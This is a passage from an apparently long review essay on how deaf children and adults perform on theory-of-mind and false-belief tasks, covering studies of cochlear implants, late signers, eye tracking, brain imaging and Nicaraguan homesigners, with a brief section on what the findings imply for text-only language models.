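The first results were discouraging. In 2004 Peterson tested 13 children with cochlear implants, who were eight years old on average. Only one passed every false-belief task, compared with 71% of hearing preschoolers. But these children had been at least two when they received their implants, so they had missed much of the period in which hearing children learn to talk.

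Peters, Beer and colleagues (2021), in *Theory of Mind Acquisition in Children who are Deaf*, tested 25 children who had received implants between the ages of 6 and 18 months. Their average age was four years and nine months. They had about a year's less experience of speech than 25 hearing children of the same age, but scored as well on tests of using and understanding language. On six theory-of-mind tasks, they averaged 3.80, compared with 3.96 for the hearing children. Two of the tasks tested false belief. In the one with a moved object, 60% of the children with implants passed, compared with 68% of the hearing children. In the one with unexpected contents, 36% passed, compared with 48%.

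This is encouraging, but the study was too small to show that the groups were equal. With 25 children in each group and scores that varied this much, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.9 tasks, so children with early implants could really be a whole task behind. They were also an advantaged group, since about 90% of the mothers had a college or graduate degree and all the deaf children were getting speech and listening therapy at specialised clinics. Among the children with implants, those with better language did better on theory of mind even after the researchers allowed for age, with correlations of 0.42 for understanding language and 0.45 for using it.

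Pluta and colleagues also found a delay in children who had received implants at an average age of 13 months. The children watched short cartoons and answered by touching a box on a screen. At ages four and five, those with implants scored 0.88 out of 4 on false belief, compared with 2.09 for hearing children. At ages six to eight, they scored 2.08, compared with 3.00. The second difference was not statistically significant, and Meristo and Surian take this to mean that children with implants eventually catch up. But the gap shrank only from 1.21 points to 0.92, so the study may have had too few older children for a remaining difference to reach significance.

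Figueroa and colleagues told Spanish 12- to 16-year-olds a story about a girl whose violin is moved from one box to another while she is away. The teenagers estimated the percentage chance that she would look in each box. Their score was the percentage for the box where she had left the violin minus the percentage for the box where it now was. Hearing teenagers averaged 56, deaf teenagers who had received cochlear implants at about 17 months averaged 49, and those who had received them at about 33 months averaged 35. Only the last group scored clearly lower than the hearing teenagers.

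The age at which a child gets an implant is only a rough guide to how much language the child has had. *Theory-of-Mind Development in Young Deaf Children With Early Hearing Provisions* looked at 84 deaf children aged three to six who were mostly learning to speak, and reports that the hearing experience they had built up over time influenced their theory of mind. Even moderate hearing loss can matter for theory of mind. In a Dutch study, 44 children with an average age of under five, almost all of whom wore hearing aids, averaged 0.44 out of 1 on a false-belief task, compared with 0.63 for hearing children.

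### How far late learners catch up

Many deaf children who fail false-belief tasks in primary school pass them later. In *The development of theory of mind in deaf children*, Russell, Hosie and colleagues tested deaf children aged 4 to 16 and found that the 13- to 16-year-olds were significantly more likely to pass than the younger children. In Peterson and Siegal's summary of this study, which lists 32 Scottish children, 17% passed at around age 6, 10% at around 10 and 60% at around 15. There were few children at each age, so the dip at 10 probably means nothing. Even at around 15, about 40% failed a test that most hearing children pass before or soon after they start school.

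Russell and colleagues compared different children at different ages, whereas Smogorzewska and Osterhaus (2021), in *Advanced theory of mind in children with mild intellectual disability*, followed the same Polish children for two years. Their sample included 270 children who were deaf or hard of hearing and 250 typically developing hearing children. The deaf children all had hearing aids or cochlear implants and used signs to support speech. One test was of second-order false belief, a mistaken belief about what someone else believes. In the test, a boy secretly moves chocolate from the fridge to his bag, unaware that his sister is watching through the window, and the child being tested has to say where the boy thinks she will look for it.

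At seven and a half, 38% of the deaf children and 57% of the hearing children passed. At nine and a half, 63% and 81% did. The deaf children improved about as fast as the hearing children, so the gap barely changed, from 19 percentage points to 18. The deaf children were less than two years behind, since at nine and a half they did slightly better than the hearing children had at seven and a half. Some of this delay may come from reading, because the test was written and its language was difficult.

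Evidence about adults is scarcer. In one study of deaf Nicaraguans, most of those who had started signing late, many of them already adults, failed a low-verbal false-belief task. In the United States, *Understanding theory of mind in deaf and hearing college students*, by Marschark and colleagues, tested 94 deaf students and 41 hearing students on second-order false belief, sarcasm and double bluff. A double bluff is telling the truth in the expectation that the listener will take it for a lie. The deaf students did worse on all three, and it made no difference to their scores when they had learned to sign, whether they had an implant, or how long they had used it.

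This is only weak evidence against the idea that early language is what matters, because only nine of the students were native signers and the study could easily have missed an advantage for them. Late signers who get into college have also probably caught up in language more than most late signers. The test was probably written, in which case many of the native signers took it in a second language. Consistent with this, students who rated their spoken language more highly did better on sarcasm, while those who rated their signing more highly did not.

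The hearing students also did better on the control questions for the sarcasm and second-order belief stories, which suggests that some deaf students had not fully followed them. For double bluff, the groups did not differ on the control questions, but the deaf students still did worse on the double bluff itself. This result is the study's best evidence for a lasting difficulty, although it concerns a much more advanced skill than understanding that Sally is wrong about her marble.

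### Differences in testing and upbringing

Some of the gap between deaf and hearing children may come from how researchers test them. When an experimenter who cannot sign works through an interpreter, the child has to look back and forth between the interpreter and the dolls. In *Confronting the language barrier*, Jones, Gutierrez and Ludlow avoided this by filming one person who both told the stories and moved the puppets. This was a hearing man or woman who had grown up signing with deaf parents. The researchers showed the films to 27 deaf children of hearing parents, with an average age of nine, in each child's usual form of communication. All the children passed the control questions.

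On two unexpected-transfer tasks, the deaf children averaged 1.59 out of 2, not significantly below the 1.87 of hearing children of about the same age. On two unexpected-contents tasks, they averaged 1.41, clearly below the hearing children's 1.96 and almost the same as a group of hearing five-year-olds. Better testing therefore seems to remove only part of the delay. Deaf children who understood British Sign Language better scored higher on the unexpected-contents tasks, with a standardised coefficient of 0.47. This link is harder to attribute to misunderstanding the test, since the deaf children had all answered the control questions correctly.

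Only one of the 27 passed a second-order test, compared with 16 of the 23 hearing children of the same age. The Polish children were younger but did far better on their second-order test, so success rates for deaf children seem to depend heavily on which story and questions researchers use.

Results also depend on how researchers score children who miss a control question. Some exclude these children, some give them zero, as if they had failed the belief question, and others ignore the control questions. In an English study of 22 deaf children, a third failed the control questions, yet 70% of the whole group answered the belief question correctly. Peters and colleagues did not require correct answers to control questions, which may have raised the scores of both their groups.

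Only two of the 97 papers that Martín and colleagues reviewed reported checking before the test that children's hearing devices were working. In one comparison of early and late signers, the late signers took the test with two adults present and the early signers with only one. The reviewers rated only 21% of the papers as having a low risk of bias and 49% as having a high one, often because the papers gave too little information about the participants or did not address other possible explanations for the results.

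The children also grew up differently, which better testing would not change. Deaf parents are used to getting a deaf child's attention by sight and touch, and they keep interactions going longer. Hearing parents often rely on their voices, and studies have found them less responsive and more directive with deaf children. So native signers may benefit from their parents' skill at communicating with a deaf child, as well as from having a language. Martín and colleagues cite one study that found no relation between how well hearing parents signed and their children's theory of mind scores, though few hearing parents may sign well enough for a relation to show.

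Hearing mothers also talk less about thoughts and feelings with deaf children than with hearing ones. In one study, the mothers of deaf children who scored below 75% on a false-belief task used fewer and less varied words for mental states than the other mothers did. But as in the picture-book study of hearing mothers, these mothers may have been adapting to what their children could already follow.

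## Whether late language delays the concept or only the answer

A late signer who fails a false-belief task may understand that people can hold false beliefs but lose track of the story or misunderstand the question. In that case, late language would delay the child's ability to answer correctly without delaying the concept of belief.

Some findings already count against this objection. Late signers did better on photograph questions than on belief questions with almost the same wording, and they were behind on low-verbal tasks as well as ordinary ones. But the child still has to choose something in a low-verbal task, and so has to work out what the experimenter wants to know. Eye tracking avoids this problem because the child only watches a film.

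Even so, failing a silent test would not prove that a child lacks the concept. Meristo and Surian describe a "practice account", in which children can already represent beliefs but need experience to do it well. A child watching the Sally story has to notice what Sally sees, remember it while other things happen, and recall it when she comes back. Conversations about what people think exercise these skills, so a child who has had few such conversations might fail whether or not anyone asks a question.

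### Where deaf toddlers look

Meristo, Morgan and colleagues (2012), in *Belief attribution in deaf and hearing infants*, tested ten deaf and ten hearing toddlers in Sweden, averaging 23 months old. All 20 had hearing parents. Five of the deaf toddlers had cochlear implants and five had hearing aids, which they had received at about age one on average. None was proficient in Swedish Sign Language.

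Each toddler sat on a parent's lap and watched cartoon clips in which a cat chased a mouse through a Y-shaped tube with a box outside each of its two exits. In the false-belief clip, the cat saw the mouse hide in one box and then left the screen, and the mouse moved to the other box. The cat came back and entered the tube, where it stayed out of sight for 2.7 seconds while an eye tracker recorded which exit the child was watching. The true-belief clip was the same except that the cat returned in time to see the mouse move.

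This method, called anticipatory looking, measures where a child expects a character to appear. In the true-belief clip, eight of the ten toddlers in each group looked first at the correct exit. In the false-belief clip, all ten hearing toddlers looked first at the exit by the empty box, where the cat had last seen the mouse. None of the deaf toddlers did; they looked at the exit by the mouse's real hiding place, although they paid as much attention to the clips as the hearing toddlers did.

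Meristo and colleagues found it implausible that the deaf toddlers thought the mouse was calling to the cat, partly because the characters' mouths never moved. A bigger difficulty is that researchers cannot tell from anticipatory looking why a child expects the cat at one exit. A toddler who had merely learned that characters go back to where they last saw something would pass without thinking about beliefs. The study also had no deaf toddlers with deaf parents, so it could not separate the effects of deafness from those of late language.

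Meristo and Strid later repeated the chase with nine native signers, 13 deaf children with implants whose families did not sign, and 24 hearing children. Each group's average age was between four and five. Meristo and Surian report the results on a scale from −1, for looking only at the wrong exit, to +1, for looking only at the right one. Hearing children averaged 0.69 and native signers 0.47, both reliably above zero. The children with implants averaged −0.29, which was not reliably different from zero. Since the native signers were profoundly deaf and had no implants, deafness itself can't explain the other deaf children's scores.

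Another follow-up fits the objection even less well. It gave children aged four to eight both the silent chase and three ordinary unexpected-transfer stories. The eight children with implants scored above chance on the stories, averaging 1.6 out of 3, but not on the chase, where they averaged only 0.16. If language had been hiding what these children understood, they should have done better on the silent test. With only eight children, though, a few unusual scores could have produced this pattern.

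### Failed replications with hearing toddlers

Meristo and his collaborators ran all the eye-tracking studies of deaf children, with small samples. The method has also had problems in studies of hearing toddlers. It became popular after 2005, when Onishi and Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds seemed to expect people to act on false beliefs. Many similar findings followed, some from children under one.

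Later attempts to repeat these findings have often failed. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) includes a manuscript that summarises these attempts. A 2018 review covered 65 published and unpublished studies, 36 of which used anticipatory looking, and found that failed and partial replications outnumbered successful ones. Two laboratories repeated one of the best-known experiments with a large sample and help from some of the original researchers, and did not find the effect. In several studies, many participants did not look ahead correctly even in the practice clips, where no character was mistaken.

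ManyBabies 2, a large international project, therefore began with an easier distinction, between a character who knows where something is and one who doesn't. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*. The team included Baillargeon and one of the researchers from the 2012 study of deaf toddlers. The film again showed a chase through a forked tunnel. The character running away always hid in one box and then moved to the other. In the knowledge condition, the chaser saw all of this. In the ignorance condition, the chaser saw the other character enter the tunnel, then left and didn't see it hide in either box.

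The 703 adults looked ahead differently in the two conditions, as the researchers had predicted, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference. According to Zimmer, the toddlers tended to expect the chaser at the exit by the real hiding place in both conditions, and more strongly when the chaser was ignorant.

The deaf toddlers in the 2012 study also looked towards the real hiding place. The comparison with the larger study is loose, because not knowing where something is differs from being wrong about it. But if hundreds of toddlers, recruited without regard to deafness, look towards the truth in a similar film, the same behaviour in ten deaf toddlers is weak evidence of a delay. The perfect score of the ten hearing toddlers is then the result to explain. Luck is unlikely, since ten toddlers choosing between two exits at random would all be right only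 about once in a thousand attempts. It is unclear why they were so much more consistent than the toddlers in the larger study.

Toddlers may understand something about false beliefs that anticipatory looking does not capture. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, reports that toddlers judged characters by their intentions, even when a false belief about a toy's location kept the characters from achieving a good result. Nobody has settled whether the failed replications reflect a poor method or a missing ability.

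The more useful eye-tracking result for deaf children is the difference between native signers and children with implants, because it compares deaf children with each other and does not depend on what two-year-olds can do. But the comparison included only 22 deaf children, and other researchers would need to repeat it.

### Selectivity in the right temporoparietal junction

Brain imaging is another way to look for a delay. In adults, the right temporoparietal junction, a region behind and slightly above the right ear, responds more strongly to thoughts about beliefs and desires than to thoughts about photographs, physical pain or people's appearance. In young children, it responds more broadly to information about people. As children get older, the region responds less to social information that does not concern mental states, and researchers describe it as becoming more selective.

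Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children*, tested whether late language slows this change. They reasoned that if language helps build theory of mind, a late signer's brain should respond like that of a younger child who has had about the same amount of language. If late signers have trouble only with the tests, their brains should respond like those of native signers of the same age.

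The study included 33 children aged 4 to 12, recruited over four years, who were fluent in American Sign Language. Twenty-one were native signers, including six hearing children of deaf parents. The other 12 were late signers, first exposed to the language between the ages of three months and seven years, with an average age of just under three. In a scanner, the children watched a woman sign three kinds of story. Mental stories described what characters thought, wanted or felt, such as a pirate who thought there was gold behind a house. Social stories described people's looks or relationships, such as two girls who play on the same soccer team. Physical stories described objects and events.

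Calling the region's average response to each kind of story M, S and P, the researchers calculated

selectivity = 100 × (M − S) / (M − P)

Selectivity is 100 if the region responds equally to social and physical stories (S = P), and 0 if it responds as strongly to social stories as to mental ones (S = M).

Native signers averaged 55.4 and late signers 25.5. This means that late signers' response to social stories was about three-quarters of the way from their response to physical stories to that for mental ones, while native signers' was a little under halfway. The later children had started to sign, the less selective the region was, even after the researchers adjusted for age. However, only eight late signers produced usable scans for this comparison, and the uncertainty range for the gap between the groups was about 4 to 54 points.

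Richardson and colleagues argue that the late signers did not simply have trouble following the stories. Their right temporoparietal junction responded strongly to the mental stories, and the brain regions that process language showed no sign of a delay. The late signers differed in that this junction also responded strongly to the social stories, a pattern that earlier studies had found in younger hearing children.

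The children's answers to ordinary questions are harder to reconcile with a delayed concept. The researchers gave them one theory-of-mind test in sign language and another mostly in pictures, and also analysed the false-belief questions separately.

| Questions | Late signers | Native signers | Worse for children who signed later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed test, all questions | 75% | 83% | Yes |
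| Picture test, all questions | 78% | 75% | No clear effect |
| Signed test, false belief only | 80% | 82% | No clear effect |
| Picture test, false belief only | 52% | 61% | No clear effect |

The last column adjusts for age, which matters because the late signers were about a year older on average. The picture test had only five false-belief questions, so it could have missed a real difference. Still, late signers were clearly behind only on the signed test, as we would expect if the language of the test was the problem.

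Richardson and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the signed format caused the late signers' difficulty. All the children, including the late signers, did better on false-belief questions with a signed story than with pictures alone, which suggests that the story helped them. The signed test also covered harder ideas that the picture test left out, such as lies, sarcasm and beliefs about beliefs. But this difference in content doesn't explain the results for questions about right and wrong, which both tests included. Late signers got 70% of these right in sign language, compared with 91% for native signers, but the groups did equally well with pictures, at 74% and 73%. Part of the late signers' difficulty therefore seems to have come from the signed format, even though they were fluent.

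It is also unclear what the lower selectivity means for the children's understanding. Selectivity was unrelated to scores on either test. Age of first signing made no difference to how the children's brains responded to a silent animated film about characters' thoughts and feelings, and among 36 adults, age of first signing did not predict selectivity. The late signers may have been thinking about characters' minds during the social stories too, perhaps wondering whether the two soccer players liked each other. The scans can't distinguish this from an immature concept of belief.

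However, the researchers recruited only fluent signers, and most of the late signers had started fairly young, so they may have been the late signers least likely to show a delay on simple false-belief questions. Richardson and colleagues suggest that any remaining delay in such children affects only more advanced ideas.

### Children who change languages

Late signers who are still learning a language had little language early on, and they may still have less than other children now. Children adopted from abroad can help separate these two differences, because they grew up hearing one language and then had to start again with a new one.

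*The Link between Language and Theory of Mind* (Geren, Snedeker and Shafto, 2009) tested 45 children from Eastern Europe and Asia whom English-speaking American families had adopted at the age of two and a half or later. It compared them with 45 American-born children whose English was equally advanced but who were nearly three years younger on average. The adopted children had no second language to rely on. Of the 15 tested in Russian or Mandarin, only five still knew basic words such as "house" and "dog", and only one could understand sentential complements.

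On ordinary false-belief tasks, 36% of each group passed. On low-verbal tasks, in which children chose pictures for a character's thought bubble, 49% of the adopted children passed, compared with 20% of the younger ones. The adopted children were also better at English complements, but this did not fully explain their advantage on the low-verbal tasks.

The objection can be right about some children, since ordinary tests made the adopted children look no more advanced than children almost three years younger. But the adopted children also show that children don't need age-appropriate skills in their current language to represent a false belief. This is a problem for the idea that people have to put a belief into words each time they reason about it. In one experiment that does support that idea, adults did worse on a nonverbal false-belief task while repeating speech than while tapping a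 rhythm. Geren and colleagues reply that repeating speech also brings meanings to mind, so it may interfere with more than language.

Two explanations for the adopted children's advantage remain. They may have needed language to acquire the concept of belief, and then kept the concept after they had forgotten the language. Alternatively, being older may have helped them directly, by improving their memory or their ability to ignore their own knowledge. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no comparison group of the same age with better English.

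Like the adopted children, late signers are often much older than the hearing children who pass false-belief tasks, but several studies have found late signers behind even on tasks that need little language. If age were enough, they should benefit from it as the adopted children did. This suggests that having a language early in life matters even if the child later loses it. The comparison is inexact because the studies used different tests and groups. Most of the adopted children had also lived in institutions, and their average nonverbal score was about 90, where 100 is typical, so they may have been slightly behind for other reasons.

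### Everyday social competence

In *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects*, the philosopher Endre Begby (2023) argues that researchers have put too much weight on false-belief tasks, and that the results must be weighed against observations of deaf people in everyday activities that require complex social coordination. Begby does not think that failing the tasks is a decisive reason to believe that people with delayed language have a distinctive social impairment. Saying that they do may stigmatise them and distract from the difficulties they really face.

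Some evidence supports this argument. Meristo and Surian point out that deaf children of hearing parents may communicate and form relationships without difficulty even when they score as low as autistic children on false-belief tasks. They also cite a study by Peterson and Wellman in which such children, aged 5 to 12, failed standard false-belief tasks but explained well, in terms of what people think, why a character had acted on a false belief. Predicting what Sally will do may be harder than explaining it afterwards, because her search in the wrong place draws attention to her false belief. A child who can explain her search has at least some understanding of false belief.

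But everyday competence is weak evidence that someone understands false belief, because most everyday beliefs are true and someone who predicts behaviour from the facts will usually be right. The homesigners in Nicaragua got on well with other people but failed both low-verbal false-belief tests, so social skill may not require a full understanding that people act on false beliefs.

Begby's conclusion is therefore a persuasive warning against describing late signers as socially impaired, but it gives less reason to doubt that they have a narrower delay in reasoning about false beliefs. That delay appears on some tests that need little or no language, though not all, and native signers generally don't have it.

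### What a delayed answer would mean for models

Meristo and Surian describe several ways a lack of conversation could cause deaf children to fail theory of mind tests. These explanations can be combined, but each has different implications for a model that learns only from text.

| Account | What late language delays | Could it affect silent tests? | What follows for a text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
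| Pragmatic | Understanding what the experimenter is asking | No | Text may teach it to answer without giving it the concept |
| Practice | Skill in using a concept the child already has | Yes | Text may offer practice, but the concept must come from elsewhere |
| Triggering | The activation of an innate ability | Yes | The model has no innate ability for text to activate |
| Constructivist | The concept itself | Yes | Text may supply some of what children use to build the concept |

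The pragmatic account probably explains part of the delay, given how the adopted children and Richardson's late signers did on verbal tests. It can't explain failures on silent tests, so if the eye-tracking results are reliable, late language must also delay something else. Silent tests can't show whether late language delays practice, activation or the concept itself.

The failed replications make the results from deaf toddlers less certain, but they also weaken the main evidence that hearing infants understand false belief before they can talk. If infants do not have the concept, children must acquire it later, and language becomes a more plausible source.

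If late signers have the concept all along, as Westra's account implies, their failures reveal little about models. Only the constructivist account makes deprivation studies directly relevant to whether a model could get the concept from text. Even then, on the version that Meristo and Surian take from the psychologist Michael Tomasello, children learn that views can differ through exchanges in which they express their own views and other people respond, and a model that only reads has no such exchanges.

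## Deaf people in Nicaragua and Peru with a new language, a late one or none

Late signers in Australia or the United States learn an established sign language with many signs for thinking and knowing. In Nicaragua, researchers have tested deaf adults who learned a sign language when it was brand new, others who first learned it as teenagers or adults, and homesigners who never learned one. With these groups, researchers can study what happens when part of a language is missing, and what people can learn from decades of social life without any established language.

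### A language that began in a school

Until the late 1970s Nicaragua had no schools for the deaf, and most deaf children grew up apart from one another. In 1977 a school for special education opened in Managua. Kocab (2022), in *The Emergence of Natural Language Quantification*, puts the first group of signers there at 50. The teachers tried to teach Spanish through lip-reading and finger-spelling, which Begby likens to teaching children to read before they can speak. The children did not learn Spanish this way, but they gestured to each other in the schoolyard, and over the next 10 to 15 years their gestures grew into Nicaraguan Sign Language.

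New children arrived every year and learned from the older ones. Researchers call the original group, who had only each other to learn from, the first cohort. The second cohort, who arrived in the language's second decade, had a working language to learn and made it more complex.

According to Begby, the language gained specific signs for mental states fairly late. This is probably because such signs are hard to invent. A child can point at a dog or act out eating, but can't point at someone's mistaken belief that the dog is outside. Adults who had learned the early version also tended to have trouble picking up later additions, so many still used few mental-state signs even after younger signers had them.

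First-cohort signers were fluent in their own version of the language and, unlike homesigners, had a community that used it. Studying them can therefore help test whether conversation is enough to develop theory of mind when the language has few words for what people think.

### The same adults two years apart

Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, tested eight first-cohort and ten second-cohort signers in 2001 and again in 2003. The signers described videos of events involving beliefs or desires, which let the researchers compare how often they used verbs such as "think" and "know".

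Scientific American's *Ability to Guess Others' Thoughts Tied to Language Proficiency* describes a low-verbal false-belief task that they also took. A series of pictures showed two boys putting a toy under a bed, then one boy leaving and the other moving the toy. The signer completed the series by choosing a picture of the boy who had left looking either under the bed or in the toy's new place.

In 2001 the first cohort used fewer mental-state verbs than the second and did worse on the picture task, although its members were older. Over the next two years the first cohort came to use more mental-state signs and did better on the task. Gagne and Coppola note that its members still did not get perfect scores.

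The difference between the cohorts in 2001 could have many causes. The first cohort started at a new school and spent its early years there among children who had no more language than they had. The cohorts may also have differed in ways unrelated to beliefs. National Geographic's *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought* reports Pyers's view that some spatial skills also depend on language.

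The change within the same adults is better evidence because most of these differences cannot explain it. Each person's childhood, early schooling and age of first signing were the same in 2003 as in 2001. More social experience is also unlikely to explain the change, because the first cohort had already had decades of it. Pyers and Senghas argue that "even 25 years of social experience" cannot replace mental-state vocabulary.

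Retesting leaves some other explanations open. The signers may have done better the second time because they had taken the test before. They could also have realised that people can be mistaken before they started using a sign for "think", and the realisation gave them a new reason to use it. Two rounds of testing can't show which change happened first. The first cohort had eight people, so a few of them could account for much of the average gain.

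It is also unclear what the signers gained. The paper concludes that learning language "drives the development of a mature theory of mind". But Pyers told Scientific American that people have an implicit understanding of others' beliefs from early on and need advanced language "to unlock the ability to productively use it". If so, the first cohort had some grasp of belief all along, as Westra's account would predict.

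Many members of the first cohort did badly on false-belief tasks while they had few signs for mental states, even though they had talked with each other for most of their lives. This suggests that conversation alone is not enough and that its content matters. Text has plenty of the vocabulary that the first cohort lacked. But people with few signs for thoughts probably also talk less about thoughts, so the study cannot separate the effect of having the words from the effect of conversations that use them.

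### Starting to sign as a child, a teenager or an adult

In *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, Morgan and Kegl (2006) tested 22 signers in Bluefields, on the Atlantic coast. By the time of the tests, new learners could acquire the full language from fluent adults. The participants all had hearing parents and had started learning the language at a school for the deaf, at ages from 5 to 33. Since they all learned it in the same place, they differed mainly in when they began.

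The test used thought-bubble stories like the one about the boy who hooks a boot. In another, a man thinks he sees a fish in the sea, but it is a mermaid. Two of the four stories involved a false belief, and participants had to get both right to pass. Everyone answered the two true-belief stories correctly, so they understood how thought bubbles worked.

Ten of the 11 people who had begun to sign by age 10 passed, compared with four of the 11 who had begun later. If the starting age made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 40. Morgan and Kegl conclude that going without language until after about age 10 can lead to lasting trouble with false belief.

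However, the individual scores, regrouped below, do not show a sharp change at 10.

| Age at which they began to sign | People | Passed the false-belief stories |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 to 14 | 8 | 4 |
| 17 to 33 | 5 | 1 |

These numbers fit a gradual decline at least as well as a cut-off. The one person in the last row who passed had begun to sign at 29 and was 35 at the time, so starting very late does not rule out passing.

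Years of signing did not predict success across the whole group. An eight-year-old passed after one year of signing, while a 26-year-old who had started at 12 failed after 14 years. More years of signing may have helped the late learners, since all four with five years or less failed and four of the seven with six years or more passed, but there are far too few people to be confident of that.

Morgan and Kegl also showed the participants a short wordless cartoon and asked them to retell it. A man called Mr Koumal sees a rich woman drop a bundle of banknotes. An angel and a devil argue over whether he should return it, and a beggar takes the money without his noticing. Five fluent adult signers from Managua had all mentioned the same eight mental states in their retellings, so the researchers counted how many of the eight each participant mentioned.

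Early learners mentioned an average of 6.6 mental states and late learners 5.6, a difference that could be due to chance. Five of the eight people who had failed the false-belief stories still mentioned six or seven. But only three of the eight mentioned that someone did not know something, and only two mentioned the beggar's deception. Ten of the 14 who had passed mentioned both.

So the people who failed could talk about wanting, doubting and deciding, and had trouble mainly when one character was unaware of what was happening. A retelling is weaker evidence than a prediction, since a participant may describe what is on the screen without working out what anyone believes. But the retellings make it hard to argue that these people had no theory of mind, and Morgan and Kegl do not argue this. They knew the participants well and report that those who failed and those who passed talked to each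 other every day about their beliefs, desires and thoughts.

There was no standard test of Nicaraguan Sign Language, so some late learners may have failed because they did not fully understand the instructions. Their success with the true-belief stories makes this less likely.

### What homesigners can and cannot do

All the late learners in Bluefields had been signing for at least two years. The four homesigners in Gagne and Coppola's study had no established language. The researchers compared them with six first-cohort signers and the eight hearing adults who had little or no schooling.

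Participants learned the rules of the test by playing it. Each first chose among stickers in six rounds. Some rounds had an obvious choice, with one pristine sticker and the others crumpled, while others were a matter of taste, such as two smiley faces of different colours. The plate of fake cookies came next.

In the matchbox task, participants matched tools with objects. They might match a pen with a notebook and a pitcher of water with a mug, which left a packet of cigarettes and a lockbox. Everyone matched the matchbox with the object that could be lit. When they tried to light it, they found a key in the matchbox. The experimenter then replaced the objects with similar ones, left the tools in view and ran the task again. This time, the matchbox belonged with the lock.

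A member of the research team who had stayed out of sight then came in and played the same rounds, pretending to know nothing about them. Before each choice, the participant marked on a laminated sheet what the newcomer would pick. Each correct prediction earned 5 córdobas, up to a total of 70 (about $2.75), a good incentive by local standards. The sticker rounds came first again, so participants could learn that another person's taste might differ from their own.

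| Group | People | Mean age | Language | Mean years of school | Passed cookie task | Passed matchbox task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 4 | 31.5 | No established language | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| First-cohort signers | 6 | 41 | New sign language, from age 2 to 5 | 10.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Unschooled hearing adults | 8 | 33 | Spanish from birth | 0.4 | 4 | 3 |

Everyone who failed the cookie task, whatever their group, predicted that the newcomer would choose the plate with two cookies, which they knew held the most real cookies, and never the plate with one. Those who failed the matchbox task likewise always matched the matchbox with the lock, so the homesigners were not guessing. Bad memory can't explain these answers either, because a participant who had forgotten the trick would have gone by appearances and answered correctly.

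Besides passing the false-photograph task, the homesigners did well on tests of what another person sees. In the easier one, the experimenter held up two pictures back to back, such as a cat and a cap, and all the homesigners could tell which one the experimenter was looking at.

In a harder test, participants had to work out how an object looked from the other side. The experimenter put a mug or a toy truck on a turntable between them, and the participant chose from four photographs the one that matched the experimenter's view. The three groups did about equally well, and all did better than chance. One homesigner struggled, mostly choosing the photograph of their own view, and so did one hearing adult. Some hearing adults reasoned aloud, saying that they saw the driver's side and so the experimenter must see the passenger's. Their group did not score higher, so talking through another person's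 view does not seem to have helped here.

Once the newcomer had discovered the fake cookies or the key, everyone correctly predicted what the newcomer would choose next. Gagne and Coppola take this as evidence that homesigners understand that seeing something leads to knowing it. But a participant who always predicts that people will act on the facts would get these questions right without thinking about knowledge. The picture-card test is better evidence because its right answer differed from what the participant could see.

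A remaining worry is that the experimenters were hearing. Deaf people often find that hearing people know things they themselves could not have found out, such as that someone is running down the hall. Gagne and Coppola acknowledge that deaf participants may therefore credit hearing people with too much knowledge. A homesigner might have assumed that the newcomer had somehow heard about the cookies, even though the experimenter stressed that the newcomer had not seen the game before. That would explain the failures even if homesigners had no general difficulty with false belief. A deaf newcomer whom the participant knew well would make the test fairer.

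### Homesigners as communicators

Begby thinks the way homesigners communicate is strong evidence that they understand other minds. They make sure the other person is looking before they gesture. They settle on a small set of stable gestures instead of inventing a new one each time, and they repeat or change a gesture when the other person seems not to understand. They also take turns and build on what came before in the exchange.

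His argument draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who saw communication as cooperative. If a man is looking for his glasses and someone tells him he wasn't wearing them when he came in, that person must realize he doesn't know this. Anyone who regularly tells people useful things therefore seems to keep track of what they know.

This is good evidence that homesigners are sensitive to gaps in other people's knowledge, but a gap in knowledge is different from a false belief. To help the man, a homesigner only has to notice that he doesn't know where his glasses are. To predict that he will look in the kitchen, the homesigner has to understand that he wrongly believes they are there. Homesigners could be good at the first and poor at the second.

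Gagne and Coppola suggest that the homesigners may not fully understand even that someone who has not seen a thing does not know about it. Their tests can't settle this, because the researchers never asked participants whether the newcomer knew what was in the matchbox. They could easily have asked the other two groups, but asking a homesigner would be difficult without a shared sign for "know".

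Gagne and Coppola suggest that homesigners might do better on eye-tracking tests, but a good performance would be hard to interpret, given the failed replications with hearing toddlers.

### The hearing adults and ten years without improvement

The hearing adults' low scores make the homesigners' failures harder to interpret. Most of these adults farmed full-time, and the rest worked in family food businesses. They had hardly been to school, which may teach skills the test requires, such as answering questions when the questioner already knows the answer. Gagne and Coppola also point out that these adults spent most of their time with people they knew well, who could fill in whatever they missed.

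However, schooling alone did not make the difference, since the first-cohort signers averaged more than ten years in school and did no better than the hearing adults. The study had no group with both schooling and an established language, so it can't show how ordinary schooled Nicaraguans would do on these tests. If many of them also failed, the problem would be with the tests.

The hearing adults are a better match for the homesigners than the other comparison group is. Like the homesigners, they had almost no schooling and lived among family and neighbours, and they were of similar age, so the two groups differ mainly in language and hearing. None of the four homesigners passed, compared with four of the eight hearing adults, but these samples are small.

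Five of the six first-cohort signers had taken the same test about ten years earlier, and they had not improved since. This is hard to reconcile with the gains Pyers and Senghas found over two years on the picture task. If learning mental-state signs had given first-cohort signers a general understanding of false belief, it should also have helped them on the tasks with cookies and matchboxes.

Gagne and Coppola think that the first cohort still had too few mental-state signs, and contrast them with deaf Australians who learned an established sign language late and did improve as adults. Alternatively, the two tests may require different things. In the picture task, the signer sees the whole story laid out and only has to choose how it ends. In the cookie task, the signer has just been fooled and has to set aside what they found out.

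The comparison with Bluefields supports the view that the kind of language matters as well as its timing. The early learners there had begun to sign between the ages of 5 and 10, later than these first-cohort signers, but 10 of the 11 passed. They had learned a more developed version of the language. But they took the thought-bubble test, which may be easier than the test with the newcomer.

### Thirty-five deaf children and youths in Peru

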